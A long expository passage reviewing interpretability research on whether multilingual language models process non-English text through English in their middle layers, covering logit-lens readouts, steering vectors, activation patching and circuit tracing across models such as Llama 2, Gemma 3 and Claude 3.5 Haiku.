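To go beyond one example, Wendler's group had to decide which language a token belongs to. This is often impossible because tokens such as "an" occur in English, French and German. They found 139 single-token Chinese words in Llama 2's vocabulary that have single-token English translations. They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after discarding any that could start with the same token as their English translations.

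They built three tasks from these words:

- **Translation:** four words with their translations, then a fifth word to translate
- **Repetition:** the same layout, but the model only has to copy the word
- **Cloze:** two completed examples, then a sentence with a missing word, such as one describing something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens

For each layer, they recorded the probability of the correct word in the target language and of its English equivalent. For words of several tokens, they added the probabilities of every token that could begin the word.

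The models with 32, 40 and 80 layers showed the same pattern on translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and jumped in the last five layers. German, French and Russian gave similar results, as did Mistral 7B.

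The repetition task gave a different result for Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose at least as early as that of the English one. Wendler's group suggest that tokenization may be the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The detour through English seems weaker when a language has its own tokens for words.

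The Estonian results count against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when the task was to repeat a word, Estonian behaved more like Chinese than the other languages did, and it overtook English in the middle layers. Copying a word may not require the model to determine its meaning first.

### Why the group rejects literal translation

Wendler's group also examined how much of the hidden state has to do with output words at all. Their measure, token energy, compares the direction of a state *h* with the directions of all *v* token vectors $u_t$, the rows of *U*:

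$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_s\sum_t \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

A typical token vector scores about 100%, while a state that points mostly in directions unrelated to any token scores much lower. In the largest Llama 2, translation into Chinese went through three phases. The table also gives the entropy of the lens's probabilities, which would be 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

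| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rising to 30% | Chinese |

In the English phase, the lens has narrowed the next token down to the equivalent of two to four candidates, but the state still points mostly away from the token vectors. Wendler's group take this as support for their view that the model works in a concept space, where "flower" is only the token nearest to the model's concept, rather than a translation that the model then works from.

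A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, for the meaning "flower", for language (English positive, Chinese negative) and for everything else. Let the vector for "flower" be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the vector for 花 be (0.6, −0.8, 0), so that the English word is tied a little more closely to the meaning. A state of (10, 0, 30) contains no English at all. Its scores are

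$$z_{\text{flower}} = 0.8 \times 10 = 8, \qquad z_{\text{花}} = 0.6 \times 10 = 6$$

Softmax over these two tokens turns the gap of 2 into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a later layer changes the second number to −5, the scores become 5 and 10, and 花 gets more than 99%. The readout switches from a high probability for the English token to a high probability for the Chinese one, although the model never represented an English word.

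Token energy does not prove that this happens in Llama 2, because a model could also score low by holding an English word in a small part of its state and using the rest for context. Even the final layers, where the model is about to write a Chinese word, reach only 30%. The measure shows that the middle state contains much more than an English word, but not whether later layers use the English part.

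### Content words and grammar words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued for a more English-centred view. They studied free writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin rather than single words with one right answer. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, the lens showed the English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) before the model wrote the French ones, but it did not do this for "du" and "le".

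Researchers had four models write 720 sentences and checked, for each word, whether an English equivalent had appeared in the middle layers. Nouns and verbs often had one, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. For Mandarin, the share of all words with an English equivalent was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B.

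Schut et al. attribute part of this ranking to training, since Aya supports 23 languages and Gemma 2 officially supports only English. They also suggest that smaller models have less room for separate representations. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest share of English, so size alone cannot explain the ranking.

This method can't identify the language of a word that is spelled the same in both languages. If "water" appears in the middle layers before a model writes the Dutch word "water", it could be either English or Dutch. Schut's group therefore marked these words as a separate part of each total. They may have missed some in German, because their list of test words shows no overlap between German and English even though it includes "Bus", "Radio" and "Taxi", which differ from the English words only in the capital letter.

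The matching was also generous. GPT-4o received a list of English words and fragments from the middle layers and picked the one closest to the word the model wrote. An exact translation or a close synonym counted as a match. In one of the worked examples in its instructions, "how" counts as a match for the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". The example lists have 11 to 14 entries, so some matches will arise by chance. Repeating the matching with lists from unrelated words would show how many. The method also looks only for English, so it would not have detected a German word that appeared while the model was writing a Dutch sentence.

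Even so, the difference between content words and grammar words is informative. A model that composed its sentence in English and then translated it would need English articles and prepositions too. If the middle layers instead hold concepts, we would expect English labels mainly for words with a distinct meaning.

A more recent result seems to conflict with this. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up the probability of all English function words, such as articles and prepositions, with English as the source language and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target. The total rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. But this measure counts any English function word, while Schut's group looked for the English equivalent of the word the model went on to write. A model can give English words in general a high probability without doing so for the English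 equivalent of its next word.

### Steering with English vectors

The logit lens only reads the hidden state, so Schut and colleagues also intervened on it. They computed a topic vector for each of 72 words by subtracting the average hidden state of one set of sentences from that of another, for example sentences about love minus sentences about hate. They did this separately in each language. While the model continued a prompt, they added two vectors to its hidden state:

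$$h \leftarrow h + 5\,v_{\text{topic}} + 10\,v_{\text{language}}$$

The second vector pushed the model toward the intended output language. A test counted as successful if the sentence contained the chosen word and the text did not become incoherent or repetitive.

Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut's group argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well, and conclude that the models choose these words in English.

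The result counts against a concept space that is neutral between languages, but not against the one Wendler's group describe, which lies nearer to English and would also favour English vectors. Topic vectors from different languages were very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, and adding language vectors could bring them closer.

The quality of the vectors may also matter. A model that understands English best probably represents the topic of an English sentence most clearly, so the English vector would contain less noise. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which would fit either explanation.

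Another of their experiments fits a shared space better. They mixed the hidden states for the same question about a capital city in two languages:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

If each state is the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language, mixing changes only the language. Accuracy on the mixed states generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, and the answer usually changed only in language. All four models were most likely to answer in English.

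### Models with other training mixes

If the English phase reflects the training data, it should weaken or change language in models trained on a different mix of languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya 23 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B on word translation among 13 languages. When translating from English into Chinese, Llama favoured English until the last layers. Chinese-LLaMA favoured Chinese at most depths, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results from decoding the middle layers of Chinese Llama.

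In Aya, several languages had noticeable probability in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language. Although English had the highest probability, Trinley and colleagues suggest that Aya draws on related languages instead of relying on one pivot language.

Their example is not ideal for detecting an English pivot, because the English word is already in the prompt. Wendler's group avoided this by translating from German, French and Russian. Trinley's statistics over all 54 translation tasks are more useful. The output language significantly changed the lens's probabilities for 12 of the 13 languages, but the input language did so for only 7. We would expect this from a method that reads the model's preparation for its next word.

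Trinley's group also applied Kojima and colleagues' neuron-ranking method to text that mixed two languages. Most of Aya's highest-ranked neurons were in layers 27 to 31, similar to the late clusters that other studies found in newer models.

A broader comparison supports the link with training. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the translation task between non-English languages. The probability of English alternatives remained high in Llama 2 7B, but was lower in Aya 23 8B and lowest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. Apertus also moved toward the target language in earlier layers. In the models they tested, instruction tuning made little difference to how English the middle layers looked.

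*OpenSeal* (2026) followed the Chinese cloze task through the training of two 7-billion-parameter models. Both went through an English phase around layer 24 and then shifted to Chinese. English was generally weaker in the model trained on multilingual text than in the one whose only multilingual data was parallel text, especially in layers 30 and 31.

Further training can also move the English phase. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) gave English science questions to Qwen 3 8B, to a version with extra training on Japanese text, and to that second model after further training to write its reasoning in Japanese. The original Qwen shifted to English earliest. The two Japanese-trained models had similar curves until the last few layers, where one shifted toward English and the other away from it. Jinnai could only compare English with non-English tokens, because Japanese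 and Chinese share so many characters.

Words read from intermediate layers can be in languages other than English. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes early evidence from Qwen 3.6 27B, in which Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" appeared while the model processed ambiguous sentences. A token read from the middle layers may therefore label part of the model's processing rather than the next word it will write.

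### What a vocabulary readout leaves out

The logit lens can only produce tokens from the vocabulary, which gives English an advantage. The table shows the average number of tokens per word in the list that Schut's group used.

| Model | English | French | German | Dutch | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.31 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
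| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.39 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.80 |
| Aya 23 35B | 1.31 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.47 |

A single-token word has its own row in *U*, which can lie close to the word's meaning. The first token of a multi-token word is shared by every word that begins with it, so its row cannot lie close to any one meaning. None of the Mandarin words on the list is a single token in Mixtral, so a middle state that represented "flower" equally well in English and Mandarin would probably still show up as English.

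Tokenization doesn't fully explain this, though. Wendler's group found the English phase even when every Chinese word they tested was a single token. Gemma 2 splits Mandarin words the least of the four models, but has the highest share of English equivalents.

Some researchers have adapted the method to longer words. *LinguaMap* (2026) joins the decoded pieces into whole words before identifying their language. *Copy First, Translate Later* scores a word of several tokens by adding each correct piece to the prompt in turn and reading the probability of the next:

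$$\log p^{(j)}(w) = \sum_{i} \log p^{(j)}(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This lets researchers compare words of any length. But once the first piece of a French word is in the prompt, it strongly suggests that the word is French, so the later pieces are weaker evidence about which language the model favoured at the start.

The logit lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of a model as it does at the end, though training doesn't require this. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that the readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers and uses only the last ten layers. In those layers it found pieces of romanized words, which are spelled in Latin letters instead of their usual script. Some Latin-script tokens in the middle of a model may therefore belong to the target language rather than English.

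In the first half of Llama 2, the lens gives almost equal probability to every token. Even so, the hidden state may already contain the meaning of the input in directions that have no effect on the token scores. Later layers can use those directions even though the lens cannot detect them.

This limits what the method can reveal about the translation of the input. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for that translation more directly, by reading the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 3B at the position of a Swahili word that describes a social group. The best rank of the English equivalent averaged below 40,000th place in a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. This is evidence against word-by-word conversion into English in that model, but only weak evidence, because the model is small and the lens reads out the next token. A model could understand a Swahili word without being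 about to write its English translation.

### Lenses that need training

A natural remedy for the mismatch between layers is to train a correction for each one. The tuned lens does this with a matrix $A_j$ and a vector $b_j$:

$$p^{(j)}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)\right)$$

Training adjusts both until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Wendler's group avoided this method. When Llama 2 translates "fleur" into Chinese, its final output is 花, so training would favor a correction that turns a state near "flower" into one near 花. In the three-number example, the correction could read the target language from the third number and subtract 5 from the second. The lens would then show Chinese in the middle layers, whether or not the model had passed through English.

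Bayazit and colleagues tested both lenses on open-ended questions in ten languages other than English. As expected, the plain logit lens gave much of the probability to English, while the tuned lens shifted it toward the language of the question. They suggest that the tuned lens may partly replace the middle layers' own signal with the final layer's.

The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the layers in another way. It measures how a small change in a middle state affects the final states at the same position and later ones, and averages this effect over many texts:

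$$J_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(j)}_{t}}\right], \qquad p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_j h^{(j)})\right)$$

Here *t* is the position of the state and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The result ranks the words that the state tends to make the model output at some point, not only as the next word. Gurnee and colleagues report that the method gives meaningful readings in earlier layers than the logit lens does. They used a thousand texts that resemble the model's training data.

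Those texts can determine which language appears. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens produced "London" from layer 26 of Qwen 3.5 9B, and the Chinese lens produced 伦敦, the Chinese name.

Across the tested layers of this model, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% to 80% of prompts. In Ministral 3 8B they differed on 64% to 100%, whereas two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on at most 10%. English and German lenses also differed often, so the effect is not limited to languages with different scripts.

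According to He and colleagues, Gurnee's group took English tokens from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English. The results of He and colleagues make that inference unsafe. When the two lenses produced different words, they still relied on the same underlying feature of the token vectors in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. In these cases, the hidden state seems to contain something that "London" and 伦敦 have in common, and the lens determines which language the word appears in.

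The plain logit lens is not fitted on any texts, so this result does not directly undermine the Llama 2 findings. But it shows that equally reasonable methods can decode the same hidden state into an English word or a Chinese word.

### How far the readouts separate the three versions

Wendler's and Schut's studies both found English words in the middle layers when the model was about to write in another language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) takes them to suggest that models translate into English, reason there and translate back. This goes further than their evidence, because neither study found an English version of the whole input or showed that later layers need the English word to produce the final one.

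Some findings count against literal translation. English grammar words seldom appear alongside the content words in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, most of the hidden state represents something other than an output token, and several languages can have noticeable probability at once. A defender of literal translation could reply that the model translates only the important words. That weaker claim is hard to distinguish from the claim that the model works in a concept space where English words are the nearest labels.

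The logit lens is even less able to distinguish a shared concept space from one in which language identity persists throughout. A state could carry a strong signal for French in directions that barely affect the token scores, and the lens would still show English. Bayazit's group demonstrated this kind of mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer, they modelled the distribution of each language's hidden states, then calculated which distribution best fitted a new state. This method favoured the language of the question in layers where the logit lens still gave English a large share.

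The two methods measure different things, so both results can be right. The distributions come from hidden states for text in each language, so they are good at recognising the input language. The logit lens is better at detecting which words the state is close to producing. Bayazit's group point out that there is no known correct answer to check either method against.

English words decoded from the middle layers are good evidence that those layers are organised in a way that favours English, at least in models trained mostly on it. Whether the model uses the English words themselves is a causal question, which activation patching can test by copying a hidden state from one run into another and observing what the model then writes.

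## Copying internal states between prompts to find the order of steps

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. If the output changes, the copied state must contain information that later layers use. A classifier or the logit lens cannot establish this. Researchers can repeat the copy at every layer to estimate when different kinds of information appear. They have used this method to test whether the content of a model's answer is determined before its language, as the translate-reason-translate account suggests.

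The method needs two prompts. The model first runs on a donor prompt, and the researcher saves its hidden states. The model then runs on a recipient prompt, and the researcher overwrites one state at layer ℓ:

$$h^{(\ell)}_{\text{recipient}} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{\text{donor}}$$

Researchers usually copy the donor prompt's state into the recipient prompt at the last token, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. The later layers then run normally and can still use the rest of the recipient prompt through attention. A copy made at too early a layer usually has no effect, because later layers bring in the recipient's own information again. The copy takes effect once the donor's information has reached the last token and later layers no longer replace it.

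Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Copying internal states between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not the ones that make the answer a country, because both runs share them.

### Easy and hard directions for the same sentence

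In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer used sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. The prompt for the good direction is the donor and the prompt for the bad direction is the recipient, so both express the same content.

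Each prompt contains five example translations, then the source sentence, then the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer copied only the state at the final token, one layer at a time, before the model wrote its first word.

A successful copy could carry the content of the sentence or only the choice of language. To separate them, they compared four donors:

- **Matched:** the state for the same sentence in the good direction
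- **Shuffled:** the state for a different sentence in the good direction
- **Mean:** the average state over all sentences in the good direction, rescaled to a normal length
- **Mean difference:** the recipient's own state plus the average difference between the two directions, $h_i + (\bar h_{\text{good}} - \bar h_{\text{bad}})$

Only the matched donor brings in the content of the sentence being translated.

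The study covers 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs, both directions have the same target language, so copying can affect only the quality of the translation. In the other 15, the target languages differ, so copying can switch the output from one language to the other. Nine further comparisons use questions from Belebele, the multiple-choice reading test, that the model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

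### English at layer 16, content at layer 17

In six pairs, the donor prompt asks for English and the recipient prompt asks for another language. The table shows how much the copy raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation, measured by chrF++, which counts shared sequences of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Donor | Copied at layer 15 | Copied at layer 16 |
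|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Copies before layer 15 raised the score by less than 2 points. From layers 15 to 16, all four donors switched the output to English, and 68% to 94% of outputs ended up in English, depending on the pair. Whether the donor came from the right sentence made no difference. The model could still write a relevant translation with the wrong donor because the source sentence remained in the recipient prompt.

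The donor's content began to matter at layer 17. In pairs with the same target language, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. The effect was much clearer in the reading test, where accuracy with the matched donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about chance for four options.

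Qian and Scherrer say that the English default also precedes content in the reading test. The test cannot show this order because its answers are the letters A to D, which are the same whatever language the model is set to write. It confirms only that content becomes available at layer 17.

Closely related target languages separated much later. When the donor prompt's target language was Swedish and the recipient's was Norwegian Nynorsk, or the donor's was Russian and the recipient's was Ukrainian, the typical switch came at layer 24. But at most 12% of the Nynorsk outputs (roughly 18 sentences) and 8% of the Ukrainian ones (roughly 12) switched. The logit lens gives better evidence for layer 24, because letters that only one of the two related languages uses began to separate there without any intervention.

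### Two more models and a failure of sparse features

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two larger models. The last two rows give the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one, in chrF++ points.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Closely related targets | 24 | 28 | 24 |
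| Advantage at the English switch | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Advantage at the content layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The order is the same in all three models. But in Llama, the switch to English builds up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13, and the matched donor already has a small but statistically significant advantage at layer 13. The two steps overlap there, so the one-layer gap between them is only approximate.

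They also tried to cause the switch in Gemma by removing sparse features tied to the recipient's language, adding features tied to the donor's, or doing both. English outputs stayed at their normal 0–5%, whereas copying whole states or adding the mean difference raised them to 76–97%. Using up to 100 features or four times the strength did not help. At layers 15 and 16, the 50 highest-ranked features accounted for only about half of the direction that causes the switch, compared with 80% at layer 13.

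The language signal may still have a sparse form. The dictionary rebuilds Gemma's states with an error 4–10% as long as the state, which could hide a language difference of similar size. The features also failed in Qwen, but the error there was 27–55%. In Llama, the error was so large that Qian and Scherrer did not attempt the test.

The features were more useful for checking the order. When Qian and Scherrer removed the sentence-specific features from the matched donor in Gemma, the English output improved by 4.6 points at layer 16 but got worse by 3.6 at layer 17. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen features did more harm at both layers. The sentence-specific features seem to interfere at layer 16 but help at layer 17.

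### A default or an early instruction

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 a default English signal. It cannot be a literal translation of the input, because a translation would express the content of the sentence, and an average over many unrelated sentences works just as well. On this interpretation, English is an output setting that the model starts from and later changes, not the medium in which it thinks.

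The difficulty is that each donor prompt names English as the target language and includes five translations into it, so the copied state may simply encode the request for English.

The mean-difference donor makes this explanation more likely. If every prompt carried the same English default at layer 16, the recipient would already have it, and subtracting one average from the other would cancel it out. The subtraction leaves only what distinguishes prompts that ask for English from prompts that ask for something else. The experiment therefore shows how early a request for English can take effect, but not that the model leans toward English when the prompt asks for another language.

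Donors for other languages support this reading. The donors that worked at layers 15 to 17 were those whose target language was well-resourced and written in the Latin alphabet, apparently including German. The German donor turned most outputs into German, which a signal for English could not have done. When the recipient's target language was Kashmiri, which Gemma writes very badly, donors for languages such as Russian and Ukrainian took effect at layer 17, so the Russian donor's last-token state must already contain the request for Russian by then. Russian donors may usually need a later layer because the recipient's own target language competes more strongly than Kashmiri does.

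Donor prompts asking for Chinese or Hindi switched at most 44% of outputs from prompts that asked for Khmer, mostly when their internal states were copied at layers 22 to 24. So English is easier to impose in the middle layers than Chinese or Hindi. This is some evidence of a lean toward English, but German also seems easier to impose, and the alphabet may be part of the reason.

Qian and Scherrer use the logit lens as a check that does not require copying a state from another prompt. They read the last-token state while Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, so the prompt did not ask for English. The total probability of Latin-alphabet tokens rose from about 50% at layer 15 to 81% at layer 17, but Nynorsk uses that alphabet too. The check does show an English phase, but English function words peaked at layer 22, five layers after the content became available. The English source sentence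 could also have raised their probability.

Two other experiments test for a default language by removing language information instead of importing English. In one, Srivastav's ablation pushed Chinese output toward English. However, Srivastav derived the removed direction by comparing English with Chinese, so the test favours English as the alternative.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter for the target language and those that matter for meaning. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. To find the language heads, they gave the model example translations in a mixture of languages, then replaced one head's output at a time with its average on correct examples. They found the meaning heads in the same way, using unrelated sentences as the example translations. The two sets hardly overlapped.

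When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the top 1% of language heads in Gemma 3 12B, translations into English stayed in English, while translations out of English mixed several languages within a sentence. They conclude that English is a "strong default behavior". The translations into English fit that conclusion, although the prompt still named English and other heads may have carried that information. The mixed-language output fits less well, because a model that simply fell back on English would have written only English.

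### What one position can show

In each copy, Qian and Scherrer change one vector at the end of the prompt. The model processes the source sentence at earlier positions and may work out its meaning there many layers before any of it reaches the last token. "Content at layer 17" therefore refers to the layer at which the meaning reaches the last token, which may be well after the model has understood the sentence.

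Much of the information that arrives at the last token probably concerns the first word of the translation, since the model predicts that word from the last token. Qian and Scherrer warn that a copy can fail even if the model has the information, because other positions may hold it. For example, copying from a Swedish donor prompt might fail because later layers use the word "Nynorsk" in the recipient prompt again, or because the two translations begin with the same word.

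Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish showing that a state is sufficient to produce a behaviour from showing that it is necessary. Successfully copying an English-target state shows that the state is sufficient to make the model write English, but not whether the model needs an English signal to translate Kashmiri into Chinese.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, avoided English and also copied states from a second position. Their donor prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and their recipient prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Copying the last-token state before layer 12 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. From layers 12 to 16 it became "lemon" in Italian, and after that "book" in Italian. The last-token state therefore encoded the output language at an earlier layer than the concept, even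 without an English donor, though the gap was smaller in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. They then copied states from the word to be translated, starting at different layers and continuing to the last. The model produced "book" in Chinese when the copying started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, so the concept was available at that word before it reached the end of the prompt. Averaging the concept's states over prompts with five input languages, none of them English, made the translation more accurate, whereas it should have blurred the concept if each language had its own version. This is good evidence that concepts are separable from the input language. It does not settle whether the shared form is neutral, because a model that converted all five words into the English "book" would also benefit from averaging.

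### The order depends on what counts as content

The steps occur in a different order for factual questions than for translation. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copied last-token states from English questions into questions in other languages. Suppose the donor prompt is an English question about the capital of France, and the recipient prompt is a Spanish question about the official language of France. Copying at certain middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM can produce "París", which answers the donor question in the recipient's language. Copying at later layers also transfers the language, and copying at still later layers transfers the answer itself.

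So the type of fact requested appears first, then the language, then the answer. Whether content comes before language therefore depends on whether "content" means the question or the answer. In translation, both prompts have the same task, so patching can detect only the later content step, the answer.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also examines word order. In one example with Llama 3 8B, the correct output is "green car" in French for the recipient prompt and "red chair" in Dutch for the donor prompt. The noun comes first in the French phrase, and the adjective comes first in the Dutch one. Copying the donor's internal state into the recipient at layer 14 changes the next word from the French for "car" to the French for "green". Copying at layer 17 produces the Dutch for "green", and copying at layer 19 produces the Dutch for "red".

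The study finds this order in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, but the evidence for a separate word-order step is weaker than this count suggests. In two of the eight, both with the small model mGPT, the effect on word order alone rounds to zero. The comparison also uses the layer with the largest effect, and a copied state tends to have its largest overall effect in the late layers, when little of the recipient's processing remains.

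A simpler observation from the same study is a better test of literal translation. While Llama 3 translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the logit lens ranked the English word "apple" above "red". A model that first composed an English phrase and then translated it word by word would reach "red" first. The English words seem to follow French word order, which fits better with a concept space whose nearest labels are English. In mGPT, whose training data had no dominant language, the study found no English in the middle layers.

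Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the closest match to the staged account in *Paths Not Taken*. They gave Llama 3.2 3B factual questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and combined the logit lens with patching. The English answer reached the last token by about layer 17, and the feed-forward parts of layers 22 to 27 then did most of the conversion into the language of the question.

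| Study | Model | Order at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Target language, then concept |
| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM, EuroLLM | Type of fact, then language, then answer |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B | Word order, then language, then concept |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B | Switch to English, then content, then closely related languages |
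| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | English answer, then its form in the target language |

These orders conflict less than they appear to, because "language" also has two meanings. Dumas and colleagues measure when the request for a particular output language, such as Japanese, reaches the last token, which can happen in early layers. Lu and colleagues measure when the model turns its answer into a word in that language, which happens only near the final layer.

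In every version of the account, the request for Japanese must pass through the middle layers, so an early language signal doesn't help distinguish between the versions. Literal translation would produce the late conversion that Lu and colleagues found, but "Buddhism" at layer 17 could still be the nearest label for a concept that the later layers express in Japanese.

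## Tracing circuits and features across languages

Activation patching can show the layer at which a piece of information reaches a position, but not how the model computed it. Researchers study that computation by tracing circuits, the chains of internal components that lead from a prompt to an answer. Neurons are hard to interpret as parts of a circuit because a single neuron often serves several unrelated functions. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Many researchers therefore work with sparse features, which more often correspond to one recognisable concept.

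### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward parts with features in place of neurons. In simplified form,

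$$z^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(E^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \hat m^{(j)} = \sum_{\ell \le j} D^{(\ell \to j)} z^{(\ell)} + c^{(j)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the input to the feed-forward part of layer ℓ, $z^{(\ell)}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat m^{(j)}$ approximates the output of layer *j*'s feed-forward part. Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*, and keeps most features at zero on any given token. Each feature is computed from the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the approximated outputs of that layer and every later one. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features.

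The team then drew a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing how strongly each feature affects other features and the answer. The graph keeps the original model's attention weights fixed and adds error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. The team grouped features with similar meanings by hand and tested the groups by changing them in Haiku itself.

The prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and each ended with an opening quotation mark. The three graphs were similar. Features for smallness at the word for "small" and features for opposites at the final token led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language from cues such as the quotation mark and determined which language's word for "large" the model produced. Lindsey and colleagues then swapped each of the three sets of features: those for smallness, opposites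 and language.

| Ingredient | Where the swap took place | Source of the new features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite → synonym | Middle layers, final token | An English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" → "hot" | Early layers, at the word "small" | An English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, final token | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

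The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activations. The answer changed at about four times the normal value, with little difference between the three languages, and the team applied six times.

The swaps do not settle whether the model uses a shared concept space or translates the Chinese prompt into English, because English-derived features should work in a Chinese prompt under either account. Placing features from a Chinese prompt in an English one would have been a useful check on whether the sharing works in both directions. The graphs are more informative. In them, the features for largeness lead to a feature for writing "big" in Chinese without an English word in between, which favours a shared concept space over literal translation.

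English does have a special position at the output, where it is roughly Haiku's default language. The largeness features connect more strongly and directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, while French and Chinese answers depend more on extra features for specific words in those languages. The features for the English quotation mark mostly suppress other features that would turn the answer away from English.

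Lindsey and colleagues call this a multilingual representation with English as the default output, which is close to the view of Wendler's group. Shared features with stronger connections to English words would also explain why the logit lens shows English in the middle layers of other models.

### How many features two languages share

Three prompts about one word are a small sample. For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. If *A* and *B* are the sets of active features in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap at a given layer is

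$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

With 100 active features in each version and 40 in common, the overlap is 40 of 160 distinct features, or 25%. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as the baseline.

The first and last layers had mostly language-specific features, while the middle layers shared many more across languages. Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, most noticeably between Chinese and the two European languages. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic says the shared proportion was more than twice as high in Haiku. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and they may also differ in training data.

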